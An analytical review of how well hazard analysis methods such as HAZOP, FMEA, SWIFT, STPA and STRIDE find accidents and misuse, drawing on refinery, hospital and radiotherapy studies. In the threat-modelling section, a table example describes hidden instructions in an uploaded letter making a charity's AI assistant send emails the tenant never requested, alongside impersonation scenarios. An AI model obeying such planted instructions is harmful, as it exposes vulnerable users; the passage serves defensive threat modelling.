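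The Process Improvement Institute reports a more direct test of HAZOP. At several sites, two equally expert teams each did a HAZOP of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. The overlap reveals little about scenarios that both teams missed, because the teams presumably used the same drawings and method. The consultancy also doesn't say how many sites or scenarios were involved, so the 5% could be a single scenario out of 20.

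MacGregor's comparison is far less favourable to HAZOP. He runs an engineering firm and advocates a method called Process Flow Failure Modes, in which the leader lists possible failures along the path of the process before the meeting. He took three completed HAZOPs from the oil and gas industry and applied his method to the same facilities. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes and his method listed 1,682.

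The third facility, a unit that breaks down heavy oil, offers the best comparison because both methods had a full team. The HAZOP listed 688 causes, including 95 with no equivalent in the other study. The rival method listed 1,470, including 1,024 with no equivalent in the HAZOP. MacGregor says the rival method's list would not contain duplicates. If so, the two studies together found 1,565 different causes, and the HAZOP covered about 35% of them.

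However, a longer list of causes does not necessarily cover more hazards. The recommendations are more informative, because each one means that a team thought something needed attention. The rival method produced 123 recommendations and the HAZOP produced 95, so more than twice as many causes led to only about 30% more recommendations. But 111 of the 123 concerned causes that the HAZOP team had not listed, which suggests that the extra causes were not just padding.

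MacGregor was not neutral, and a new team repeating the HAZOP might also have found many new causes. He would have needed a second HAZOP of the same unit to separate the effect of the method from the effect of a second look. He finally estimated that one leader's studies in a year could leave 32.5 serious scenarios unidentified, but that figure depends on two assumed rates of 10%. If each rate were 3%, the estimate would be about three scenarios.

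The HAZOP teams did find things that his advance lists could not contain. In the first two facilities, these included the physical position of equipment, the lack of a fitting where methanol entered the pipes, and the risk of forest fires. People who worked at the site raised most of these. *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study* (Suokas and Karvonen) likewise found that computer-built fault trees missed some of the hazardous deviations that people identified with HAZOP.

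### What quality audits measure

An auditor can check a HAZOP against a plant's drawings without waiting for an accident. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), an Indonesian study, compared the safeguards listed in 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns and pressure relief valves, with those on the plants' drawings. The lists' completeness varied significantly with the leader's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. It also tended to improve when teams repeated a HAZOP in later years.

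The researchers could count against the drawings, a separate list that studies of hazards usually lack. But they measured what share of the safeguards teams identified, not what share of the hazards. A team that overlooks a relief valve will probably think the plant is more dangerous than it is. In the solvent tank example, the serious problem was a safeguard that did not exist, and no drawing would show it. Teams that keep careful records may also search carefully for hazards, but the audit didn't test that.

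The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not properly analyse start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. It also says that 70–80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017), from the same consultancy, says that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards in those phases.

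The 80% figure is plausible because an auditor can see whether a study has a section on start-up. The 10% figure is harder to interpret because calculating it requires a total number of hazards, which presumably came from the consultancy's own method. The consultancy also sells the more complete analysis it recommends.

The paper's two main claims are that a HAZOP done well finds nearly all the major accident scenarios, and that more than four in five of the audited HAZOPs leave out something essential. If both are true, the first claim applies to fewer than a fifth of them.

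Poor records limit every kind of audit. In Rushton and colleagues' survey, some companies wrote an entry for every guide word, some recorded only hazards, and a few recorded only the items that led to an action. If an accident scenario is missing from a report that lists only those items, a reviewer can't tell whether the team overlooked it or discussed it and decided the existing safeguards were enough.

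### Why teams miss scenarios

Practitioners most often mention start-up and maintenance as the gap in HAZOP. A HAZOP normally begins from a drawing of the plant in steady operation. But an operator may fill the empty solvent tank by hand with the automatic controller switched off. A distracted operator can then cause "more flow", and the automatic controls no longer help. To find this hazard, the team has to apply the guide words to each step of the filling procedure as well as to the pipes.

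The drawings a HAZOP team works from can also be wrong. In MacGregor's third case, the team assumed that hand-operated valves were in the positions shown on the drawings. If someone had left open a bypass around the solvent tank's feed valve, the team's analysis would not have matched the actual plant.

Dividing a plant into nodes makes the work manageable but can hide failures that affect several nodes at once. MacGregor found that teams considered the failure of each valve separately and assumed that this covered a loss of compressed air. But many valves depend on the same air supply and would all move together if it failed. His first HAZOP included no failures of shared systems. Miller and Lakhani describe a related habit, which engineers call "double jeopardy", of dismissing a severe scenario because it requires two independent failures, although major accidents often involve several.

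A HAZOP also depends on its leader and schedule. In *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013), an experienced leader writes that the two most common problems he sees are too little time and a poor or missing design review beforehand. Organisers often fix the number of days before the leader has looked at the drawings. If the design is immature, the team spends the meetings working out how the plant should operate instead of how it could go wrong. Feltoe also describes designers who answer every deviation with reasons why it can't happen, and dominant managers who make others withdraw. Premortems try to relieve these same social pressures. Guide words make a team discuss a topic, but junior engineers may still be unwilling to contradict their managers.

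Specialists agree that long sessions tire people. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers say that productivity falls sharply after a morning session and recommend meeting for only half of each day. MacGregor's two cases give mixed evidence of this decline. In the first, the HAZOP team listed 96% as many causes as the rival method in the first node but only 20% as many in the last, which could reflect fatigue or a shortage of time. In the second, the figure rose from 46% to 90%.

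Finally, the prompts are useless if nobody knows the answer. A team can ask about an unexpected reaction and still miss it because everyone thinks the two chemicals are safe together. Attempts to automate HAZOP show that generating deviations from a diagram is easy, but working out which ones matter takes people who know the plant. Pasman and Rogers report that experts judged only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one program, HAZID, to be correct and useful, although developers of other programs claim much better results.

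### Is HAZOP's model of accidents out of date?

Leveson argues that traditional methods fall short even when done well, because they assume accidents come from failed components or from deviations in operating conditions that lead to such failures. That assumption worked better when plants were simpler. Software does not wear out or break as a valve does, but it can do exactly what its developers intended and still cause an accident if they misunderstood what the plant needed. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and software rely on models of the plant that can be wrong.

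Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The safety devices worked as designed, but the design was unsafe because closing the outlet trapped the gas. The pressure rose until a reactor exploded.

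This is a good example of an accident that did not start with a component failure, but it is weaker evidence that a different method would have prevented it. Leveson analysed the accident afterwards, when the causes were known. The designers and operators had all believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. That was once true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. A team drawing control loops in advance could have shared this false belief. The explosion also happened during a restart, the phase that practitioners say HAZOP teams most often neglect.

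The fertiliser plant is stronger evidence for Leveson's view. A team of STPA experts analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well, yet it identified the causes of the incident and the corrections that would have prevented it. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team had not looked closely enough at missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controls, conflicting commands, and operators' false assumptions about the automation.

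The comparison favored STPA, however, because the HAZOP had already missed a cause of the incident and so could not win on the main test. A fair comparison would also include incidents that a HAZOP had predicted, to see how many of those STPA would miss. The missed requirement concerned what should happen when a reactor tripped, which is not steady operation. The case therefore fits both Leveson's explanation, that HAZOP is poor at finding flaws in control logic, and the practitioners' explanation, that teams give too little attention to abnormal phases.

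The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Leveson calls HAZOP "very powerful" and says it has served the process industry well. The Process Improvement Institute accepts that teams miss scenarios and that gaps in chemical knowledge have led to spectacular accidents. They disagree about whether a HAZOP that covered every phase of operation would find most of the scenarios that teams now miss. Researchers could test this by giving several plants' original designs to HAZOP teams required to analyse start-up, shutdown and trips, and to STPA teams with the same number of hours, then counting how many later incidents each team predicted. They would need to choose the plants without regard to whether either method had failed there.

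Both sides have an interest in the answer. The consultancy earns money from HAZOPs, and it can blame almost any miss on a failure to meet its conditions, so its claim is hard to disprove. Leveson declares no competing financial interests, but STPA is her own method and much of her reputation rests on it. She also acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many of the published ones compared experienced HAZOP teams with beginners in STPA. On present evidence, HAZOP looks dependable for physical deviations in a familiar process, such as blocked pipes and overfilled tanks, but less so where software and people act on wrong information.

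### Why accident rates don't settle the question

HAZOP's wide use shows that companies and regulators value it, but it also leaves researchers without a comparison group of plants that don't use it. Even if accidents became rarer as HAZOP spread, other changes could explain the trend. The 1992 US standard, for example, also introduced requirements for training, maintenance and the control of changes to a plant. Companies that adopted HAZOP voluntarily before then may already have been more careful than their competitors.

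Accident rates also depend on money. Turner cites an insurer's report that links falls in the oil price to more major accidents a few years later, possibly because companies cut safety engineering when designing new facilities. A researcher who compared years of high and low prices could mistake the effect of budgets for an effect of HAZOP. Comparing plants just above and just below the size threshold for the US standard would control for the oil price, but the smaller plants would be exempt from all of the standard's requirements, not just the hazard analysis.

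None of this would show what HAZOP adds to the designers' own knowledge. Feltoe says that a design review, which checks whether the plant will work, should come before a HAZOP, in which the team tries to break the design. Companies could therefore measure what HAZOP adds with little extra work. Before the first HAZOP meeting, the leader could ask the design engineers to list every hazard they already know about, and after the last meeting count the recommendations that concern something not on the list.

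## Do FMEA teams find the same failures, and are they the right ones?

FMEA teams go through a design or process step by step, as HAZOP teams do, but they also score each failure to decide which to fix first. These scores are less reliable than the lists of failures. Evidence from hospitals suggests that one team finds a useful but incomplete set of failures, and that a second team would find a rather different set. When two teams used FMEA on the same process, each listed 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. In four studies, about 60–70% of the incidents staff reported matched a failure on the team's list.

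### The procedure

FMEA came to hospitals from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps:

1. The organisation chooses a high-risk process and brings together people from the professions involved.
2. The team draws the process as a flowchart.
3. For each step, the team lists the ways it could fail, with their causes and effects.
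4. The team rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means that staff would probably not notice the failure in time.
5. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.
6. The team recommends changes, usually starting with the highest numbers.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer hospital. This is one of its rows, slightly simplified:

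| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Prevention | Occurrence | How staff would notice | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | Staff treat the wrong patient | The patient receives someone else's treatment | 10 | Identity check | 2 | Scan before treatment | 2 | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

This failure ranked 31st out of 36. The top failure, with a score of 400, was coaching patients to control their breathing when they didn't need to, which enlarges the area that staff have to treat.

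### Why the risk priority number misleads

A trivial failure could also score 40. Suppose a receptionist sometimes gives patients the wrong appointment time, and the team rates this 2 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detection. Since 2 × 5 × 4 is 40, the mistake gets the same priority as irradiating the wrong person.

Shebl and colleagues explain that the ratings are ordinal, so they show only the order of the categories. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product of three ratings has no clear meaning. Numbering the categories from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10 would keep them in the same order but could change the team's priorities. The wrong patient would then score 9 × 1 × 1 = 9 and the wrong appointment 1 × 4 × 3 = 12, so the minor failure would come first.

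The steps on a scale can also be very uneven. In Shebl and colleagues' study, an occurrence score of 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure that moves from 8 to 9 happens eight or nine times as often, but its risk priority number rises by only an eighth.

These flaws matter most when a team uses a cut-off. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, 26 of which used a cut-off based on the risk priority number, most commonly 100. A team that relied only on a cut-off of 100 would not treat the wrong-patient failure as high-risk. Eleven of the 26 studies avoided this problem by also setting a threshold for severity.

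Gilmore and Rowbottom propose writing the three ratings side by side instead of multiplying them. With each rating on a scale from 0 to 9, the wrong-patient failure becomes 911 and moves into the top ten. Only four of the top ten failures on this ranking were also in the top ten by risk priority number. However, the code sorts failures by severity and uses the other two ratings only to break ties. A failure coded 900 would outrank one coded 899, even though the second is almost as severe, happens constantly and is nearly impossible to detect.

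A formula cannot resolve disagreements about the ratings it uses. Before the radiotherapy team met, its members rated 34 failures separately. For half of the failures, their ratings differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. Some members had pictured a rare but serious version of the failure, while others had pictured a common, milder one. The team settled these differences by discussion, but averaging the ratings might have produced different priorities. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that the scoring procedure can change which failures come first.

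### Two teams, one process

The most direct test of whether FMEA gives consistent results comes from a doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010). Shebl recruited 14 staff from a London hospital trust and divided them into two teams of seven. Both teams analysed how the trust's hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. The teams had the same leader, ground rules, and start and end points, and each held four 90-minute meetings, or 42 person-hours per team if everyone attended.

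The teams drew similar flowcharts but listed mostly different failures. Shebl reports that 17% of the failures were common to both teams, but this figure divides the 17 shared failures by a total of 100 that counts each of them twice. The teams listed 83 different failures, of which 17, or 20%, were on both lists. Each team found about a third of the failures on the other's list, far below the 80% overlap that the Process Improvement Institute reported for pairs of HAZOP teams.

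The scores differed even more. The first team's risk priority numbers totaled 3,589 and the second team's totaled 11,585, and the teams gave no shared failure the same number. For example, the first team scored a nurse identifying the wrong patient at 12, while the second team scored it at 168. If the hospital had acted on every failure that scored at least 168, it would have addressed three of the first team's failures and 34 of the second team's.

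Generous scoring explains only part of the difference between the two teams, because they also ranked the failures differently. Their top fives had nothing in common. The first team worried most about prescribing and monitoring, including doctors who don't check a patient's kidney function. The second team's top three all concerned nurses giving doses late or at the wrong rate. Ranking the 17 shared failures by each team's scores gives a correlation of only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

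Another part probably comes from who was on each team. The first team included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. The second team had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews in its flowchart. The choice of team would also have affected what the hospital did next, because the teams made 26 and 39 recommendations and had only nine in common.

### Matching the lists to incidents

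Two teams that disagree may each have found real failures that the other missed. To check this, Shebl and colleagues compared the two teams' lists with incidents that staff at the same hospitals reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Gilmore and Rowbottom did the same for two years of incidents in lung radiotherapy.

Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) took a stronger approach in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*. They started with a list of 23 failures at a German hospital, then collected new reports for 15 months. Of the 304 reports, 133 were relevant to the analysis.

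| Study | Failures listed | Incident reports | Reports matching a listed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 83, from two teams | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 133 | 91 (68%) |

Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite an earlier radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues, in which the FMEA team had anticipated 20 of 33 incidents (61%).

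These percentages probably overstate how many kinds of failure the teams found, because a common failure counts every time it happens. In the German study, one failure, the missing or incorrect marking of an organ that the radiation should avoid, accounted for 68 of the 91 matching reports. All 91 reports concerned 11 of the listed failures. The other 42 relevant reports led the hospital to add 16 new failures. The original list therefore contained 11 of the 27 kinds of failure reported, or 41%. The reporting system may also have favoured matches, because it showed staff a button for each listed failure and they had to choose "create a new issue" to report anything else.

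The studies differ on how serious the missed failures were. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed mainly delays and mix-ups over appointments, and no patient came to harm in any of the 38 incidents. But in the German study, the 16 new failures had risk priority numbers similar to those of the original 23, and seven of the 16 had a severity rating of 8. In one, a clerk mistypes a returning patient's birthday, can't find the patient's record and creates a second one, so staff may not know about earlier treatment.

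Some of the misses occurred because teams listed things people might do wrong but overlooked things they might fail to do. Seven of the nine antibiotic incidents that neither of Shebl's teams had anticipated involved doses that nobody gave. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed two cases in which staff failed to take a scan, and the researchers say the discussion had focused on mistaken actions rather than inaction and delay. A HAZOP team would have been less likely to overlook a missing dose, because "no" is one of HAZOP's guide words.

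Shebl's teams could also have found the omitted doses in their own hospitals' database. Omitted doses were the most common type of incident there among those that involved these drugs and met the study's criteria. Reading old reports for an hour might have been more useful than another hour of discussion.

In the German study, staff reported cases of 11 of the 23 listed failures, so at least 48% of the list was real. The other 12 are harder to interpret. Some may not be real, but others may be rare or well controlled, and staff do not report everything. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems captured only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records.

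### SWIFT, a shorter alternative

In SWIFT, a team asks "what if" questions about each step of a process. Of the methods researchers have compared with FMEA here, it is the closest to what a small team could do in an afternoon.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two hazard analysis methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer used SWIFT. A second group with the same mix of jobs used healthcare FMEA, in which the team rates likelihood and severity and then decides which failures need further analysis. Nobody in either group had used such methods before. The same facilitators ran both workshops on the same day, using the same diagram of the service.

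| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The totals for shared risks differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had listed as a single item.

The SWIFT group was much faster, finding about six risks per person-hour compared with fewer than three for the FMEA group. But it only partly covered five of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious, and it missed the other seven, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. The FMEA group listed two of the three risks that the SWIFT group considered most important, but did not rate either as high.

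The results don't establish that FMEA finds more serious risks, because the FMEA group had almost three times as long and the groups judged seriousness themselves rather than from incidents. Participants' opinions don't settle the matter either, because the paper reports them inconsistently. According to the text, only the FMEA participants thought they had found new hazards, but in a table all five SWIFT participants thought so too. The clearer difference is that four of the five FMEA participants said the workshop had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, compared with one in the SWIFT group.

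If partial matches count as half, each group found about a third of the other's risks. Shebl's two teams had about the same overlap, even though both used FMEA. So changing the method may alter the list of risks no more than changing the people does. Separating these effects would require several groups using each method, and Potts and colleagues had only one group per method.

Both groups also missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified poor communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major risk, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene, the safe handling of needles or mismatches between a patient's electronic and paper records. Potts and colleagues mainly blame the diagram, which covered only the tasks the service directly controlled. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their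 treatment, but the facilitators set the topic aside because it did not fit the structure, and it never made the final list.

SWIFT is difficult to judge from its output alone. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes a larger SWIFT exercise in which groups listed 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, but that estimate cannot include risks the groups failed to list.

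### FMEA and STPA

A more basic problem with comparing FMEA and STPA is that they count different things. FMEA teams list failures, while STPA teams list unsafe control actions and then the scenarios that could cause them. Hindmarsh and colleagues found one radiotherapy study, published in 2016, that used both methods on the same type of treatment. The FMEA produced 132 failures, and the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. Whether FMEA appears to find more than STPA therefore depends on which STPA count is used, and none of these counts measures how many real hazards the analysts found.

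More recent studies of Ethos, a radiotherapy machine that lets staff adapt the treatment plan at each session, have the same problem. Hindmarsh and colleagues list two German FMEAs, from 2022 and 2024, with 122 and 111 failures. An STPA from 2022 had 119 unsafe control actions and 267 scenarios, but another from 2024 had 18 unsafe control actions and 97 scenarios. The two STPA studies presumably covered different parts of the work. If so, the scope of an analysis can affect the length of its list far more than the choice of method.

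Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment with students avoided this problem because both methods produced the same type of item. STPA had higher coverage than FMEA (p = 0.021) but took longer (p = 0.006), and both differences were statistically significant. The students did not find either method significantly easier to use or understand. Coverage was measured against the students' own combined output, so the difference is weak evidence about how well the methods find real hazards.

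Ship and car engineers often recommend combining the methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous vessels, cites two comparisons that concluded STPA covers the most important hazards for such ships. It also cites researchers who recommend using STPA with FMEA for maritime systems, and a study of automatic car brakes that found advantages and disadvantages in every method tested, including FMEA, HAZOP and STPA.

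### Estimating what nobody found

The ecologists' method of estimating a population from two overlapping catches, called capture–recapture, also gives a rough idea of how many hazards neither team found. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the hazards, its 15 hazards are 30% of the total:

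Total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different hazards, or 58% of the estimated total, which leaves about 21 undiscovered. The estimated total is very uncertain because the lists are so short, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 70.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and breaking them pushes the estimate in different directions:

- **Every hazard is equally easy to find.** In practice some are more obvious than others, which makes the estimate too low.
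- **The teams work independently.** If they share a diagram with the same gaps, the estimate will again be too low. If they have different expertise and so look in different places, it may be too high.
- **Researchers match the items correctly.** If they treat two descriptions of the same hazard as different, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.
- **Every item is real.** False items rarely appear on both lists, so they also make the estimate too high.

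The first of these errors can be large. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of a product's 10 obvious hazards, and a 10% chance of finding each of its 90 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 17 hazards, and about seven of these are found by both. From that overlap, the teams would estimate a total of about 40 hazards instead of 100. They would think they had found about two-thirds of the hazards between them, when they had found just over a quarter.

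False items can have a similarly large effect in the other direction, raising the estimate. In the example with lists of 20 and 15, suppose seven of the first team's unshared items and four of the second team's are not real. Removing them shortens the lists to 13 and 11 and lowers the estimated total from 50 to 24.

Shebl's data suit this method because both teams analysed the same process separately. Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The teams found 83 of these, or 56%, and missed about 64. This is close to the 59% of reported incidents that matched their lists. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. With only 22 incidents, the true share could be from about 40% to 77%. If either team had thought of omitted doses, the match would have risen to 20 of 22, or 91%, while the capture–recapture estimate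 would hardly have changed.

Potts and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for the warfarin service and put the total at 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110, or 58%. They counted partial matches as half. Counting them as full matches would reduce the total to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first on which risks matched. None of these totals properly accounts for problems such as poor communication with family doctors, which the shared diagram made both groups likely to miss.

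The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum for hazards that people can easily overlook, provided that most of the listed items are real. If nobody has checked the items, the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Would a second team solve the problem?

For the purpose of listing failures, low overlap is arguably a reason to use two teams rather than abandon FMEA. If each team finds a third of the failures and the teams are independent, two would find 56%, three 70% and four 80%. The gains are smaller when some hazards are obscure. In the example with ten obvious and 90 obscure hazards, the average number found rises from 17 with one team to 27 with two and 34 with three.

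A second FMEA would take considerable staff time. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises teams to allow 10–15 hours of meetings for a first, narrow analysis. Gilmore and Rowbottom kept theirs to 29.5 staff hours by having a facilitator draft the list beforehand, but other radiotherapy teams reported up to 258 hours. A SWIFT workshop would be a quicker second check. At the warfarin service, it took ten person-hours and produced 33 risks that were not on the FMEA list, although nobody checked how many were real.

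An organisation can merge two teams' lists of failures by removing the duplicates, but it cannot sensibly merge their rankings if the top fives have nothing in common. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams should discuss possible failures without giving them numerical scores.

The reply also proves less about FMEA than it seems to, because two groups talking freely would probably also find more failures than one. Low overlap is evidence against the claim that a systematic procedure makes a team's list complete, but it cannot show whether the procedure is better than ordinary discussion. None of these hospital studies included a group that talked for the same length of time without using FMEA.

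### What hospitals changed

Even teams with a good list of failures often recommended modest remedies. In Hindmarsh and colleagues' review, 62% of the studies recommended new or revised procedures, 54% more checks and 44% training. Very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of a failure. Most recommendations added to the department's workload, although one original aim of bringing these methods into radiotherapy was to drop checks that did little good. The reviewers suggest that adding a check is quicker than redesigning a process, and that hospitals often can't change the hardware or software behind a failure because it belongs to the manufacturer.

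*Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, published in 2026, describes an FMEA of how a hospital collects samples from patients before giving them antibiotics. Staff then addressed barcode errors and poor decision support in the hospital's systems, and the share of patients whose samples reached the laboratory before they received restricted antibiotics rose significantly. Unlike most of these studies, this one reports a process change with a measured benefit, but it doesn't show whether staff would have noticed the barcode errors without an FMEA.

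## Can these methods find deliberate misuse?

Methods built for accidents can find deliberate misuse, but only if the team adds an attacker. Threat modelling starts with an attacker, and teams that use it list real threats but miss many. In the first study to measure this, student teams found on average about a third of the threats on a checklist they had in front of them. None of the experiments below had a group that looked for threats without a method.

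### How attackers differ from faults

At the housing charity, an FMEA team might write that the email function could fail to send a message, send it late or send it to the wrong address. The man who poses as his former partner needs the email function to work, so his misuse involves none of these failures.

Accident analysts often assume that failures are independent. Suppose the charity has two safeguards against giving out a tenancy agreement. The assistant asks for a letter as proof of identity, and the landlord phones the tenant before sending documents. If each safeguard fails by chance one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000. But the man can defeat both on purpose, because he has an old letter and can put his own phone number in the email. A HAZOP team that dismisses "double jeopardy" would probably dismiss this scenario.

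Attackers can also keep trying. A thief who wants any tenant's bank details could have the assistant write to 100 landlords. If each landlord has a 2% chance of sending the details, the thief has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking one misuse path may also send attackers to another, whereas replacing a corroded valve does not make the next valve corrode faster.

FMEA's occurrence scores make this worse. A team might rate the misread eviction date at 7 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 140. It might rate the impersonation at 10 for severity and 5 for detection, but only 1 for occurrence because nobody has ever done it. That gives 50, well below the common cut-off of 100. A new product has no history of misuse, and the true rate could jump overnight if someone described the trick on a forum. Past records still help with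 common crimes such as password theft, which any team should expect, but they are little help in predicting who will want to abuse a new product, or how.

### Reaching misuse from deviations and losses

HAZOP and STPA are easier to adapt, because neither has to start from a broken part. A HAZOP team could start from the intended function "the tenant asks the assistant to email her landlord". The guide word "other than" would lead the team to consider a request from someone other than the tenant, or an email to someone other than the landlord. "More" would lead them to consider hundreds of emails to the same landlord. Winther and colleagues tried a similar extension by making security part of HAZOP studies, according to *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis*, which tests another safety method on security problems.

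An STPA team could start from the loss "a violent man learns where a tenant lives". The team would then ask how the assistant could mistake a stranger for the tenant, and would find the old letter. The analysis is the same whether the stranger is confused or lying, and the team doesn't have to estimate how often this happens.

Both methods can still miss deliberate misuse if the team doesn't consider it at the right step. A HAZOP team that considers only accidental causes might write "a relative uses the tenant's phone" and look for no other cause. An STPA team that does not think of stalking when it lists losses may never consider the man. None of the comparisons of HAZOP or STPA described so far measured how many attacks the methods found, so the case for using them on misuse rests on how the procedures work.

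### STRIDE, misuse cases and attack trees

STRIDE is a popular form of threat modelling that Microsoft developed. Its name comes from six categories of threat:

- **Spoofing:** posing as another person or program
- **Tampering:** changing data or software without permission
- **Repudiation:** denying that one did something
- **Information disclosure:** obtaining private information
- **Denial of service:** making a system unavailable to its users
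- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining access that the system should refuse

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, describe four steps:

1. The team draws a data flow diagram, which shows the people, software and stored data involved and how information moves between them. It also writes down its security assumptions, such as whether users have to log in.
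2. The team matches each element of the diagram with the categories that apply to its type.
3. For each match, the team goes through a checklist of specific threats and keeps those that are possible under its assumptions.
4. The team documents each threat.

The second step is what makes STRIDE systematic. The table shows the matches, with examples from the charity.

| Element | Categories | Example |
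|---|---|---|
| Person or outside system | Spoofing, repudiation | A man poses as a tenant |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone reads an email on its way to the landlord |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone copies the letters that tenants have uploaded |
| Process (running software) | All six | Hidden instructions in an uploaded letter make the assistant send emails that the tenant did not request |

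If the charity's diagram had two outside parties, one process, one data store and four data flows, the team would have 25 matches to consider. The first type, spoofing a tenant, leads the team to the man looking for his former partner.

STRIDE's categories mostly describe attacks on a system, so they fit other misuse less well. If a real tenant has the assistant write threatening emails to a neighbour, she is not posing as anyone and uses only the access she should have. A team could complete every row without thinking of her. The diagram also limits what the team considers, as it did in the hazard workshops at the warfarin service. For example, the landlord's reply to the man goes directly to his address, not through the assistant, so the charity might leave it off the diagram.

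*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, similarly reports from a test on power-grid equipment that STRIDE can miss threats that arise only when components interact. In the review's version of STRIDE, the team also rates each threat's impact and likelihood, plans countermeasures and records the remaining risk. Rating likelihood raises the same difficulty as FMEA's occurrence scores.

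Misuse cases and attack trees rely more on imagination. For misuse cases, security experts go through descriptions of what users can do with a product and brainstorm how someone could turn each function to harm. An attack tree begins with the attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it:

- Goal: learn the tenant's new address
  - Get the tenancy agreement from the landlord
    - Convince the assistant that he is the tenant, **and**
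    - Have the landlord reply to his own address
  - **Or** read the tenant's conversations with the assistant
    - Guess her password, **or**
    - Use an old tablet on which she is still logged in

The tree helps a team look for the easiest route, which an attacker is likely to choose. The charity has to block every alternative, but it only has to block one step in a sequence joined by "and".

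### What students found with STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 computer science students in the last year of a master's degree, without a control group. In the study's first two years, 41 of the students worked in ten teams to find threats to an online newspaper system that had no security controls. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a checklist of threats from a book on Microsoft's method. Each team spent about 25 person-hours. Two of the researchers then marked each reported threat as valid or invalid and counted the applicable checklist items that the team had missed.

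On average, a team listed 21 valid threats and five invalid ones, and missed 39. Mean precision was 0.81 and mean recall was 0.36. One team raised the average by finding 53 of 55 applicable threats, while eight of the ten teams found between 13% and 37%. Teams that worked longer did not find more.

All of the missed threats were on the checklist, so they can't have been obscure. The researchers had the impression that the checklist's length overwhelmed the students, who had 20 items to consider for denial of service alone. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, which can easily lead to false assurance. However, the study counted a threat as valid only if it matched a checklist item, so a team could not get credit for discovering a new kind of attack.

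In the third year, another 16 students in four teams wrote security requirements for the system, added login and permission controls, and then used STRIDE. In their first requirements, they neglected authentication (how the system verifies who someone is), although the instructions explicitly required it. After using STRIDE, they included hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and ways for customers to check that the site was genuine.

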